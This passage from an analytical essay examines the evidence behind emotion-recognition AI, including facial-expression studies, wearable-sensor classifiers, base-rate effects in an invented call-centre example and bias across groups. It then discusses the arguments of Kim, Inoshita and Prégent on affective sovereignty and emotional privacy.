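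More recent studies with less restrictive methods have found less agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. According to Barrett and colleagues, Hadza participants who heard a story about an emotion picked the expected face more often than chance only when the alternative differed in valence, such as a smile against a scowl. When they could use their own words, 65 per cent of their labels for scowling faces matched anger, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read the supposed fear face, with its wide eyes and open mouth, as a threat.

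These studies are about how people read faces. When Barrett and colleagues published their review, they found no study that had measured whether people in such societies make the expected faces when they feel an emotion.

The most ambitious reply, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), applied neural networks to 6 million videos from 144 countries and recorded which of 16 facial expressions occurred in which of thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression had its own set of associated contexts, and these associations were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world. The study was a collaboration with Google. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains that the work needed machine learning because seeing how people use expressions in daily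 life would require going through millions of hours of footage.

This is strong evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary local customs. It also addresses a weakness of the laboratory studies, which mostly show people short film clips and photographs. Keltner says in Yasmin Anwar's news report for the University of California that the result supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in our faces is universal.

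But the study connects faces to situations, not to the feelings that emotion AI needs to infer. The people in the videos didn't report what they felt. A guest who smiles at a wedding may be happy, polite or posing for a photographer, and all three would strengthen the association between weddings and smiles in every region. The 70 per cent figure measures how similar the pattern of associations is from region to region, so it isn't comparable to the 70 per cent cut-off for strong evidence. The figure could be that high even if most wedding guests weren't smiling at any given moment.

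A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people about their feelings. It compared 45,231 facial reactions with self-reports from participants in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported feeling. This is the strongest result on the defenders' side, because it uses the right comparison and goes well beyond six emotions. But the study also found massive individual differences, and a pattern that is clear across 45,000 reactions can still be a poor guide to any one of them.

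For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to copy expressions from photographs and rate what they meant in their own language. Using a neural network, they identified 28 dimensions of meaning in the ratings. Because participants were copying the faces, the results are evidence of what an expression conveys to others, but not of what anyone felt while making it. Both of these 2024 studies involved researchers at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion AI, which buyers should know, though it is no reason to dismiss the data.

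Keltner no longer defends the simplest version of the theory. In a *Debate* with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that people also signal emotion through voice, gaze, touch and movement of the head and body. This reasonable revision gives developers a good reason to add more sensors and weakens the case for products that use only a camera.

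### What current systems get right

Software that analyses faces has to detect a facial movement before it can interpret it. Around 2017, automated systems agreed with expert coders of facial movement more than 90 per cent of the time when the face was well lit, unobstructed and facing forwards. In a competition that used everyday images, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Detection will probably improve as training data grow, but even perfect detection would not establish what a lowered brow means.

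*AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Ali and colleagues, 2022) notes that most datasets record the emotion that annotators perceived rather than the one the person felt, so high accuracy usually means that the system agrees with the annotators.

Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, compared what people said they felt during an emotional task with how human observers and an automatic classifier read their faces. Reported feelings matched facial expressions only weakly, and neither the observers nor the classifier identified the feelings well. Training software to agree with human observers will therefore not make it good at identifying feelings.

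Research on wearable sensors relies more on self-report. For *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 50 hours of data from 43 people wearing camera glasses and several body sensors. The participants watched nine video clips and did seven activities, including painting, playing Jenga, eating unpleasant jelly beans and writing a letter to someone they had lost. After each clip or activity, they divided 100 per cent among nine options, so someone could report being 60 per cent amused and 40 per cent disgusted. Few datasets allow for such mixed feelings. Signals from the glasses, especially eye movements, predicted the reports better than traditional measurements of heart, skin and breathing did.

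Eye movements may reveal what a person is doing rather than what they feel. People move their eyes differently when they paint and when they flee a monster in a video game. If most players report fear and most painters report contentment, a model can score well by recognising only the activity. A test of emotion recognition should therefore check whether the model can tell a frightened player from a bored one.

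The largest comparison of physiological systems so far is Singh, Gupta and colleagues' *FEEL* (2026). They tested 16 model designs on 19 public datasets, using two signals that wristbands commonly record. These are the skin's electrical conductivity, which changes with sweat, and blood flow, which a sensor measures with light. The main task was to classify each stretch of recording as high or low in arousal, and as positive or negative in valence.

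They report results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a perfect system scores 1. Models trained on recordings from real life scored 0.79 on laboratory datasets. Models trained with laboratory devices scored 0.81 on data from custom wearables, and 0.73 on data from the Empatica E4, a wristband that many of the 19 datasets use. Models trained on expert labels scored 0.76 on datasets with self-reported labels. Results often collapse when a model moves to new people and new equipment, and these didn't.

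These results are still easy to over-interpret. Singh and colleagues describe bodily signals as "a direct, involuntary window into emotional states", but their models only distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states and high from low arousal. Fear, disgust and anger can all be unpleasant and high in arousal, so an employer couldn't tell from a correct classification which of them a worker felt. For the same reason, the results don't contradict Barrett and colleagues, who deny that particular emotions have bodily signatures.

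The labels differ too. Ten of the 19 datasets use self-reports. Eight use the stimulus, meaning that researchers labelled the data by what they had asked the participant to do. In one of these, participants lifted a chair, jumped, walked and ran, and wristband data can be used to distinguish running from standing without measuring any emotion. Only the remaining dataset has expert labels, so the 0.76 comes from training on 38 people in digital job interviews.

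An F1 score also means little without knowing how common each label is. If 60 per cent of the recordings in a dataset were labelled "high arousal", a program that always gave that answer would have a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75 for that label. Averaging the F1 scores for both labels would lower the result to 0.375, because the program would score 0 on the other label, so it helps to ask vendors which version they are quoting.

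These systems' confidence scores cannot make up for a weak label. Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that a system's high confidence is not evidence that it has identified what an emotion meant to the individual.

### A thousand calls

Suppose a call centre uses software to find angry calls. In this invented example, 50 out of 1,000 calls involve real anger. The software detects 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

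| | Angry calls | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the software's 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30 per cent, so a manager who trusts a flag will usually be wrong. Yet the vendor could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 89.5 per cent of calls correctly (40 + 855 out of 1,000), even though a program that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent correctly.

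The problem arises because anger is rare. On a complaints line where half of the callers are angry, the same software would raise 450 flags per 1,000 calls, of which 400, or 89 per cent, would be right. Results from a dataset with equal numbers of angry and calm clips are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag on an ordinary line. If the software wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of calls from people who were not angry, its flags on the ordinary line would be much more reliable, with about 81 per cent of them right.

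Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after a call is flagged. If a supervisor listens to the flagged calls before acting, the software cuts the number of calls to hear from 1,000 to 135 and still finds most of the angry ones. If each flag costs a worker money, 95 of the 135 deductions are mistakes. The example also makes the software look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that somebody knows which 50 calls involved real anger. The 80 per cent would probably be measured against annotators' labels instead.

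### Who gets misread

An average error rate can hide differences between groups of people. The best-known early evidence is a 2018 audit by Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial face-reading services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players who smiled to the same degree, and Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The audit couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knew what the players had felt, but differences in feeling can't easily explain a gap between players with equal smiles. According to Barrett and colleagues, Microsoft was telling customers at about that time that these emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial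 expressions".

The services Rhue tested are now old, so her figures don't measure what companies sell in 2026. They do show that buyers should ask how the current version performs for each group.

Culture affects both facial expressions and the data used to study them. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019) compared two ways of getting people in Japan to pose. When participants copied photographs, the target emotions were clear for all six categories. When they responded to a written scenario, only happiness and surprise were clear. A system trained on the copied faces would learn a style of expression that these participants did not use when responding to the scenarios. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (2022) finds that facial movements also differ between face databases developed in different countries,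 and notes that people recognise expressions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. If annotators share this advantage, where a developer hires them could affect how accurately they label expressions. Latif and colleagues say that current systems do not perform well in multicultural settings.

The evidence on age is mixed. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (2024) lists many studies that found no difference between older and younger adults in the expressions they produce, and several that found weaker or stronger ones. As the title indicates, the link between feeling and face may be weak in older people. A system could therefore detect their smiles as well as anyone's and still be worse at inferring how they feel.

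Developers often can't check such things with the data they have. All 43 participants in *egoEMOTION* were between 19 and 29, and most were students. The 24 women and 19 men were enough to reveal a very large difference between the sexes but not a modest one. None of the participants had the darkest of the six skin types on the standard dermatological scale, although one of the sensors worked by shining light into the skin.

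Therapists often teach autistic people to recognise the textbook facial expressions, and Barrett and colleagues report that this training does not carry over well to real life. That finding concerns how autistic people read faces, but much emotion AI starts from the same textbook expressions. An accuracy figure for the general population doesn't show how well software reads autistic people's own faces and voices. Self-report is also a less reliable check on the software for people with alexithymia, who have trouble putting their emotions into words. A low match between the software and their reports could come from errors in either.

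Small differences in error rates matter more when the emotion is rare. In the illustrative call centre, suppose the software wrongly flags 20 per cent of calm calls by workers with a particular accent and 10 per cent of those by their colleagues, but detects real anger equally well in both groups. Per 1,000 calls, the workers with the accent would receive 190 false flags, compared with 95 for their colleagues, and only 17 per cent of their flags would be correct. If they made up a twentieth of the workforce, the overall rate of false flags would rise only from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent, and the employer would probably not notice.

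## Who decides what a person's emotion means

Affective sovereignty is the norm that people have final authority over what their own emotions mean. If software marks a worker's call as angry and the worker says, "I wasn't angry, I had a cold," an operator following this norm would accept the worker's account.

Ryan SangBaek Kim, who proposed the term, and Keito Inoshita both defended the norm in 2026. Kim appeals to autonomy and dignity, while Inoshita appeals to the limits of measurement. Inoshita's argument may therefore weaken as measurement improves.

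### Kim's design right

Kim (2026), in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, traces the idea to a job candidate who was automatically rejected after a system scored her video interview low for enthusiasm. She told Kim that she had been nervous, not disengaged, and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture. She had no way to contest the score. Kim thinks privacy doesn't quite cover this problem, because privacy protects data and the dispute was about what her behavior meant. Transparency wouldn't have been enough either, since seeing her score wouldn't have let her correct it.

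Kim's remedy is to change what the system minimises. An ordinary classifier minimises prediction error, and Kim adds two further costs:

total cost = prediction error + override cost + manipulation penalty.

The override cost applies when the system contradicts what the user reports feeling. The manipulation penalty applies when it influences their emotions through coercion or deception. If the system is uncertain, or is about to act against the user's stated preferences, the best policy is to ask the user, who can then confirm, correct or decline the reading.

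Kim tested this in simulations, without human participants. The rate at which the system contradicted users' reports fell from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent, and the rate at which it repeated a mistake after a correction fell from 36.4 to 13.2 per cent. But the system also deferred to the user on roughly 70 per cent of decisions, and a system that always deferred would never contradict anyone. Deferring on a random 70 per cent of decisions would have cut contradictions to about 10 per cent, so the system did better than random deferral only if the 14.1 per cent is a share of the decisions it still made itself, rather than of all decisions.

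Kim sees the deferrals as a form of respect. But at the same rate, a worker who takes 400 calls a month would get 280 requests to check a reading of their feelings.

The simulations show that engineers can build deference into a system. Whether they should do so depends on Kim's moral claim that people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, even when a system predicts those emotions well. Inoshita tries to give a reason for deference that doesn't start from that claim.

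### What annotators would say

Inoshita starts from the labels that outside observers give. Take a written message, and fix the list of labels, the instructions and the context in which people read it. For each label c, let θ_c be the probability that an annotator drawn at random from some population would choose it. Inoshita calls this set of probabilities the meaning distribution. Its entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

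H(θ) = −Σ θ_c log₂ θ_c.

If everyone would choose "angry", the entropy is 0. If half would choose "angry" and half "tired", it is 1 bit.

Developers don't know these probabilities, so they estimate them from a few annotators. Suppose three people label a message on which the population splits evenly between "angry" and "tired". All three will say "angry" one time in eight and "tired" one time in eight, so they will agree by chance 25 per cent of the time, which gives a measured entropy of 0. The other 75 per cent of the time they will split two to one, which gives 0.918 bits. The measured entropy therefore averages 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

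| Annotators | Chance that all agree | Average measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.69 bits |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.83 bits |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.92 bits |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.99 bits |

Small panels therefore make emotions look clearer than they are. This is also true when the split is uneven. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality, the average entropy of a sample is never higher than the true entropy.

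The shortfall of 0.31 bits with three annotators is part of what Inoshita calls reducible uncertainty, because it shrinks as more people label the message. The remaining 1 bit is irreducible, because even a thousand annotators would split about evenly, and the best possible guess about the next label would be right only half the time.

Real datasets often use panels close in size to the smallest ones in the table. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments, has 28 possible labels and usually about three annotators per comment. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6 per cent of the comments.

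*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates that at least about 33 per cent of a representative classifier's error on this dataset is irreducible. The estimate is deliberately cautious, and less cautious methods gave values up to an impossible 103 per cent. Greater precision is difficult partly because annotators also make plain mistakes, and three answers are rarely enough to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion.

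### From a limit to a right

A system can give a confident label to a message that annotators would disagree about. Inoshita uses the term "epistemic gap" for the difference between the system's confidence and what anyone can recover about the individual message.

This gap is easiest to see in systems that learn from majority votes. If 60 per cent of people would call a message angry, the majority of a 101-person panel will do so about 98 per cent of the time. A system that predicts the majority's answer can therefore justifiably be 98 per cent confident, even though 40 per cent of people would disagree with the label. A well-calibrated system that predicted individual annotators' answers would be about 60 per cent confident. Developers can close part of the gap by keeping the whole spread of labels, and Inoshita recommends evaluating systems against that spread.

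A limit on measurement doesn't by itself give anyone a right, so Inoshita adds an explicit moral premise, the Principle of Interpretive Non-Delegation. Under this principle, nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative determination of a quantity that the system cannot in principle recover. Inoshita answers the charge of circularity with the example of a scale that measures in whole grams. Using the scale to settle a difference smaller than a gram would be a mistake, for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion.

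That would take authority away from the system, but it wouldn't yet give it to the subject. Inoshita argues for giving it to subjects because they have the best access to their own context, history and goals, and because wrong labels from outside can distort how they understand themselves.

### Irreducible does not mean unrecoverable

I don't think the statistics justify the words "in principle". Enough tosses will show that a coin is fair, even though the next toss remains unpredictable. Similarly, 100 annotators would let a developer measure an even split almost exactly, although the split itself would be irreducible. Inoshita's evidence is that developers can't measure the split reliably for individual messages with realistic numbers of annotators, and those numbers are limited largely by budgets.

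Software can also learn part of the distribution. Inoshita and colleagues checked whether models were more uncertain about comments that people disagreed about more. The correlation was only about 0.2 for four general-purpose language models, but it was 0.47, still far from perfect, for a model trained on GoEmotions.

If the population really does split evenly, its answers contain no single correct label. This would weaken one reply Inoshita could make, that no system can recover such a label.

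A finer scale could settle the difference, so the scale example supports only the weaker premise that nobody should give a reading more authority than the instrument's current precision justifies. That premise is enough to criticise an employer who treats today's scores as final, but it doesn't rule out better instruments.

### Observers and the person

A more serious problem is that the meaning distribution describes how observers interpret a message. Their disagreement shows that the message is ambiguous to them, but the person who wrote it may know they were furious.

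*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) compared the two perspectives in a setting close to the call centre, but with customers' written messages rather than workers' voices. The 179 participants believed they were chatting with an automated customer service agent, but human operators wrote the replies. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

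Agreement between participants and annotators averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In more than 70 per cent of the cases involving admiration, fear or relief, only the participant reported the emotion. When participants reported relief, annotators often saw gratitude, perhaps because they relied on phrases such as "thank you".

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Language models matched these labels better than human annotators did, with an average F1 score of 0.40. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other annotators scored 0.28. So a system's labels can be closer than a stranger's to what people say they feel, and still often differ from it.

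These studies support the subject's case more directly than disagreement among annotators does. They also reveal a weakness in Inoshita's version of the norm, which gives a system limited authority when the irreducible uncertainty is negligible. If a worker hides their anger so well that every annotator hears a calm voice, the entropy is 0, and the worker gets the least protection even though every observer is wrong.

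Inoshita acknowledges elsewhere that the estimated limits on prediction are not claims about anyone's "true emotion". But the argument for affective sovereignty depends on some link between the observers' labels and the subject's emotion, which the entropy formula doesn't provide.

In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim (2026) also warns against confusing the distribution of annotators' labels with lived emotion, and adds that a person's standing should not depend on whether the remaining ambiguity exceeds some threshold. Kim writes in *The Machine Is Certain*, "A design right must survive technical improvement." On this view, a very accurate system could justify a warning or further inquiry, and sometimes limited intervention, but its output would not settle what someone's emotion means. This avoids the problem of the calm-sounding worker, but only by relying on the moral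 claim that Inoshita hoped to support with measurement.

### How far to trust self-reports

People can also be wrong about their own emotions. The review *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* describes self-reports as the only direct measure of felt experience, but notes that researchers have criticised them as unreliable and inconsistent with physiology. The mismatch with physiology is a weak objection, because researchers have not found a reliable bodily pattern for any emotion category.

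Experiments on "choice blindness" are more worrying. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the first, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. Participants reported only 13 per cent of the swaps, and usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found a similar effect with ratings. They asked 88 people to rate 20 faces for sympathy on a ten-point scale, and later showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed nearly 41 per cent of the alterations. But when the experimenters said that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating on only 3 per cent of the trials.

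These experiments suggest that people may accept a false account of themselves if it looks like their own, and that a warning makes this less likely. They tested judgements about faces, so they don't show how often people misreport their feelings. But if people accept false emotion labels in the same way, a user who clicks "confirm" in Kim's system has given only weak evidence that the label was right. It would be better to ask users how they felt before showing them the label.

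Inoshita and Kim both defend the norm while accepting that people misjudge their own emotions. Inoshita argues that the subject's authority is procedural. It belongs to the person who has to put the emotion in context and take responsibility for the interpretation, and it doesn't require perfect knowledge of an inner fact. Kim similarly says that people can misunderstand themselves, and learn from friends or clinicians, without losing the right to reject an interpretation.

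I think this answers the charge that affective sovereignty assumes infallible self-knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether the subject's word should always be final. Inoshita's point about access to context holds in most cases, but a husband may recognise his wife's jealousy before she does. Inoshita leaves such cases of shared context to future work.

It is also unproven that relying on outside emotion labels causes harm. In *Delegated precision*, Kim and Park (2026) suggest how it might change the way people later read their own bodies, but they present this as a hypothesis and not "an established effect of emotion AI". They also show that relying more on a device need not damage anything. If a person's bodily signals and the device are equally reliable, each should get half the weight. If the device becomes nine times as reliable as the bodily signals, the weight given to those signals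 should fall to a tenth, even though they are as informative as before.

Even very ambitious systems would need self-reports. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* proposes that a system should count as superhuman at perceiving emotion only if its estimates match both users' own reports and expert ratings more closely than the best human expert's do. A system that passed this test could give someone a good reason to reconsider a hasty answer about how they feel. But it could hardly show that self-reports in general are worthless, because the evidence for its accuracy would depend on them.

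A strong presumption in the subject's favour remains. If someone disputes a label for their feelings, the operator should not treat the label as final, however high the system's confidence score. Current error rates are enough to support this rule, and people who accept Kim's appeal to autonomy have a reason to keep it even if errors become rare. But the limits of measurement don't show that the subject must always have the final say.

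### What an override would change for the call-centre worker

In the earlier example, a worker who is never angry still gets about 20 false flags in a month, enough to lose the bonus. A review would let a manager decide whether the label "angry" stands, while an override would leave that decision to the worker. If the worker rejected all 20 flags and the employer stopped counting them, the worker would keep the bonus.

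For this to work, the employer would have to show the worker each flag before deciding on the bonus. Inoshita says that operators should disclose the emotion the system attributed, its confidence, and how the subject can correct it. Kim wants corrections to change the system's memory and later behaviour, so that a worker with a hoarse voice doesn't have to reject the same mistake every week. The worker should also be able to reject a label without supplying another, because changing "angry" to "upset about my divorce" would tell the employer more than the software did.

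The employer could object that a worker who really was angry on 20 calls would also reject the flags, because money is at stake. This is a good objection to combining the override with the bonus rule, but it doesn't show that the software was right. If the employer is worried about how staff treat customers, a supervisor can listen to the flagged calls and check whether the worker shouted or was rude. The worker can't override the supervisor's finding by sincerely reporting that they felt calm.

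The employer might instead rename the score "sounds angry". That label describes how the worker comes across, which other listeners can judge better than the worker can. The worker could no longer use affective sovereignty to veto the score, and someone with a hoarse voice could still lose the bonus. Such a worker would need a way to challenge the software's accuracy, or a rule against paying people by their tone of voice.

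## Emotional privacy

An override lets a call-centre worker reject a wrong label, but if the worker was angry and hid it well, a correct label reveals that anger to their employer. Affective sovereignty doesn't prevent this, because it gives people the final say over what their emotions mean but doesn't let them decide who finds out about them.

Emotional privacy is a person's ability to manage how easily others can read their emotions. Reading someone's diary clearly invades their privacy. It is less clear how reading their face or voice does, because other people can already see and hear them. Suppose a woman on a station platform is trying to look calm after a bad phone call, but her jaw is tight, and a stranger on the next bench notices that she is upset. Software connected to a camera above them also classifies her as upset. The stranger has done nothing wrong, so it isn't obvious what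 she loses when the software does the same.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg raised this challenge about CCTV in 2007. He argued that if a person watching the street from a window violates nobody's privacy, neither does a camera, unless the two differ morally in how they operate. Critics replied that states have coercive power and keep records. Ryberg answered that this doesn't show how a camera violates anyone's privacy. Prégent expects defenders of emotion recognition to make the same argument.

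### Three ways to define privacy

A good account of privacy should imply that the stranger does nothing wrong and explain what, if anything, is wrong with the software. The main accounts are based on control, access or the norms of a context, and the first two have several versions.

| Account | The stranger notices | The software scores her face |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | violation | violation |
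| Classic access | violation, if unwanted | violation, if unwanted |
| Actual access | violation | no violation until someone reads the score |
| Restricted access | no violation | depends on whether the operator has permission |
| Contextual integrity | no violation | presumed violation, unless justified |

On Alan Westin's classic control account (1967), people have privacy when they can decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. The woman did not decide to tighten her jaw, so she has lost control of that information to the stranger as well as to the software. If every such loss were a violation, people would constantly violate one another's privacy.

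A later version counts only losses that result from an action for which someone else is responsible. Prégent objects that the stranger did choose to look, and that responsibility for a building-wide system is divided among too many engineers, managers and operators to assign to anyone. The second objection is weak, because a railway company that switches on the software is responsible for doing so, however many people helped.

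Classic access accounts have the same problem with the stranger, because the woman didn't want anyone to notice. Kevin Macnish's stricter version counts a loss of privacy only when someone has taken in the information. This gets the case backwards, since the stranger has understood her face while the score may sit unread on a server.

Restricted access accounts do better. On these accounts, privacy depends on whether the observer has permission under the relevant social, institutional or moral rules. Rules that let strangers glance at one another don't necessarily let a railway company analyse everyone's mood. But these accounts run into difficulty when the operator writes the rules, as when a hospital approves its own monitoring. A defender can reply that institutional permission is not moral permission. That seems right, but the defender still needs a moral reason for refusing permission.

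Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, each social context has norms about who sends information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind it is and on what conditions it is shared. A flow that breaks these norms is presumed to be a violation, and an evaluator then asks whether it serves the purposes of the context at least as well as the old flow did. In Nissenbaum's example, ten people who each glance once into a shopping cart do something different from one party that records and stores its contents. The railway company likewise becomes a new recipient of a new kind of information, even though the woman's face was visible all along.

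This is a good answer to Ryberg, and Prégent once relied on it. *Emotion Recognition Software* (2022) proposed that states and companies should not monitor emotions shown in public unless contextual integrity could justify it. In the 2026 dissertation, Prégent argues that the theory is not enough on its own. Once monitoring becomes routine, it no longer departs from the norms, so nothing triggers the second stage of the evaluation. Friends at dinner also have few settled norms about emotional data, and people disagree about how open politicians should be.

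### Actual and standing emotional privacy

Prégent starts from the fact that everyone unintentionally reveals emotion, and distinguishes two kinds of emotional privacy. A person has *actual* emotional privacy when they control a particular piece of information about their feelings in a given situation. They have *standing* emotional privacy when they are able to exercise such control, an ability Prégent describes as lasting across time and contexts.

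In an example from the dissertation, Daniel whispers a secret to a friend in a café. The friend repeats it loudly to check that he heard correctly, and a customer at the next table overhears. Daniel has lost control of the secret, but he can still lower his voice or change tables. On another visit, an employee drugs Daniel's drink and he starts blurting out private matters. This time he has lost the ability he would need to regain control.

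Expressive discretion is the freedom to choose what emotion to show, to whom and how strongly. People use it when they share a feeling with one person and not another, look away to signal that they would rather not share it, or show an emotion they don't have, such as delight at a friend's pregnancy. They keep this freedom even when they fail to hide what they feel. A woman on a platform whose distress is visible to a stranger can still turn away, smile or blame hay fever.

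According to Prégent, a loss of emotional privacy becomes wrongful when a person's expressive ability is "defeated", meaning that they can no longer meaningfully use their expressions to manage how readable they are. Someone violates a person's moral right to emotional privacy if and only if this happens. An ordinary blush therefore does not violate the right, nor do some restrictions on expression. For example, a theme-park performer in a bulky costume can do little but clap the costume's paws cheerfully, but nobody takes the clapping as evidence of how the performer feels.

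This gives Prégent an answer to Ryberg. The stranger is guessing at the woman's feelings and may revise the guess when she smiles. If a system could read her feelings whatever her expression, smiling would be pointless. Prégent compares this change to the shift from mobile phones to smartphones, in which a series of improvements eventually produced a different kind of device.

The comparison shows that differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind, but not that emotion recognition has reached that point. Prégent therefore limits the argument to "fully functional" systems, defined as perfectly accurate for everyone, in every culture and in real time. No existing system comes close, so the reply to Ryberg is conditional on such systems being built. Prégent accepts that they may never be, but thinks the argument also bears on imperfect systems that make emotions considerably easier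 to read.

It is also unclear how much emotion recognition it takes to defeat the opacity people depend on. Prégent writes that this opacity starts to erode as soon as reliable, continuous recognition becomes available. But a camera on one platform leaves the woman free to manage her expressions everywhere else, so she still has some opacity.

### A dinner, a hospital and an apology

Three scenarios in Prégent's dissertation show what defeat might look like at the individual, interpersonal and societal levels. In each, the software is flawless.

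Alfred wears emotion-sensing glasses and a watch to manage his stress. At dinner, the system detects his sexual desire whenever a friend's spouse speaks, and two other guests see his phone display "arousal spike (87%)". Without the system, Alfred could have kept the attraction to himself and let it pass, but now he may have to explain a feeling he never acted on.

Alfred has clearly lost actual emotional privacy. Prégent says Alfred has also lost standing emotional privacy, but this is harder to accept, because he can take off the glasses just as Daniel can change tables. Prégent proposes replacing the notifications with private charts that Alfred opens when he chooses. If that would solve the problem, the notifications were badly designed and not much like a drugged drink. It is also hard to say who violated Alfred's right, since he put on the glasses himself.

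The hospital scenario is more convincing. Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, comes to work glad to think about something else. A screen linked to the hospital's monitors displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her surprised colleagues. The system blocks her from signing pre-operative orders and invites her to a well-being debrief. In Leiden University's shorter version, the system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable because of a difficult divorce and worry about a child. Her employer stops her from operating, and she has to explain what is happening at home.

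Marie can't take the system off. She had kept her custody dispute separate from her work as a surgeon, but the screen shows her distress to people who now reinterpret her calm as an act. To justify this on grounds of patient safety, the hospital would need separate evidence that surgeons in her state make more mistakes, because even a perfect reading of her distress would not establish that she would operate badly. A test of her concentration might show whether she is fit to operate without revealing anything about her family. Prégent recommends a confidential check unless the hospital can show that only visible emotional data would keep patients safe.

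In the last scenario, a teenager dies in a knife attack and the interior minister apologises on television. Viewers point their phones at the screen and an app displays "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score instead of the minister's reasons, and the apology calms no one. Prégent argues that an official apology can serve its social purpose without personal remorse, much as doctors and police officers offer condolences they can't feel every time.

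This case is more contestable than Marie's because voters may reasonably want to know whether a minister is sincere. The scanning also has no single operator. Prégent concedes that if such apps become common, people may always scan public speeches, whatever the result of an ethical assessment. In practice, a right that protected the minister would have to restrict the apps' developers.

### Does emotional privacy need its own right?

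Prégent's argument for a distinct moral right goes roughly like this:

1. People have interests in choosing how to present themselves, in keeping their social roles apart and in living in a society where expressions help people to cooperate.
2. These interests depend on expressive discretion.
3. A reliable system can defeat expressive discretion even if the operator has permission, stores the data securely and shows them to nobody unauthorised.
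4. In some of these cases, the existing accounts of the right to privacy find no violation.
5. So a right that protects expressive discretion would cover wrongs that the existing accounts miss.

Other interests can outweigh this right. Prégent allows, for example, that emotion recognition might be justified in dementia care, where residents may be unable to say they are frightened or in pain.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, and Marie's case is the main evidence for it. The hospital authorised the system, so nothing is wrong under the restricted access account. Its protocols have made monitoring normal, so there may be nothing wrong under contextual integrity either. Under the Deep Self View, a recent control account, the test is whether a flow of information fits a person's stable, deeply held desires. Marie deeply wants her patients to be safe, so she may have no complaint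 on that view.

Defenders of these accounts can dispute each result. A hospital's approval need not count as moral permission. An evaluator using contextual integrity could compare the monitoring with how surgeons worked before the hospital introduced it. Marie may also have a deep desire to keep her family out of the operating theatre.

Existing rights may also expand to cover emotions. In *Privacy 6.0*, Shiner and O'Callaghan (2026) suggest that a new understanding of privacy as mental integrity is likely to shape the law significantly. If so, courts might protect emotional privacy without recognising it as a separate right. But a right centred on the mind could still fail to address Prégent's concern about losing the face as a means of dealing with other people.

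*Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025) supports both approaches. After studying emotion AI in the workplace, Roemmich calls for a human right to emotional privacy. A later chapter instead revises contextual integrity so that the purpose of an information flow is also evaluated. It adds a minimum standard from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that a dignified life requires, which includes emotions and relationships with others. A flow that would foreseeably push anyone below the minimum is unjustified until it is redesigned. Under this version, Marie's hospital could not defend its monitoring just by citing its own protocol.

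Prégent treats emotional privacy as part of informational privacy, and wants evaluators who use Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to include it among the values they weigh. The two sides are therefore closer than the call for a new right suggests. Her practical case for a separate right is that assessors tend to weigh one person's privacy against everyone's safety, and favour safety. If they recognised that society also benefits from expressive discretion, they would have to weigh one social interest against another. This is a good reason for assessors to name and consider that interest, but a weaker reason to think that no existing right could protect it.

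### Can a false inference violate privacy?

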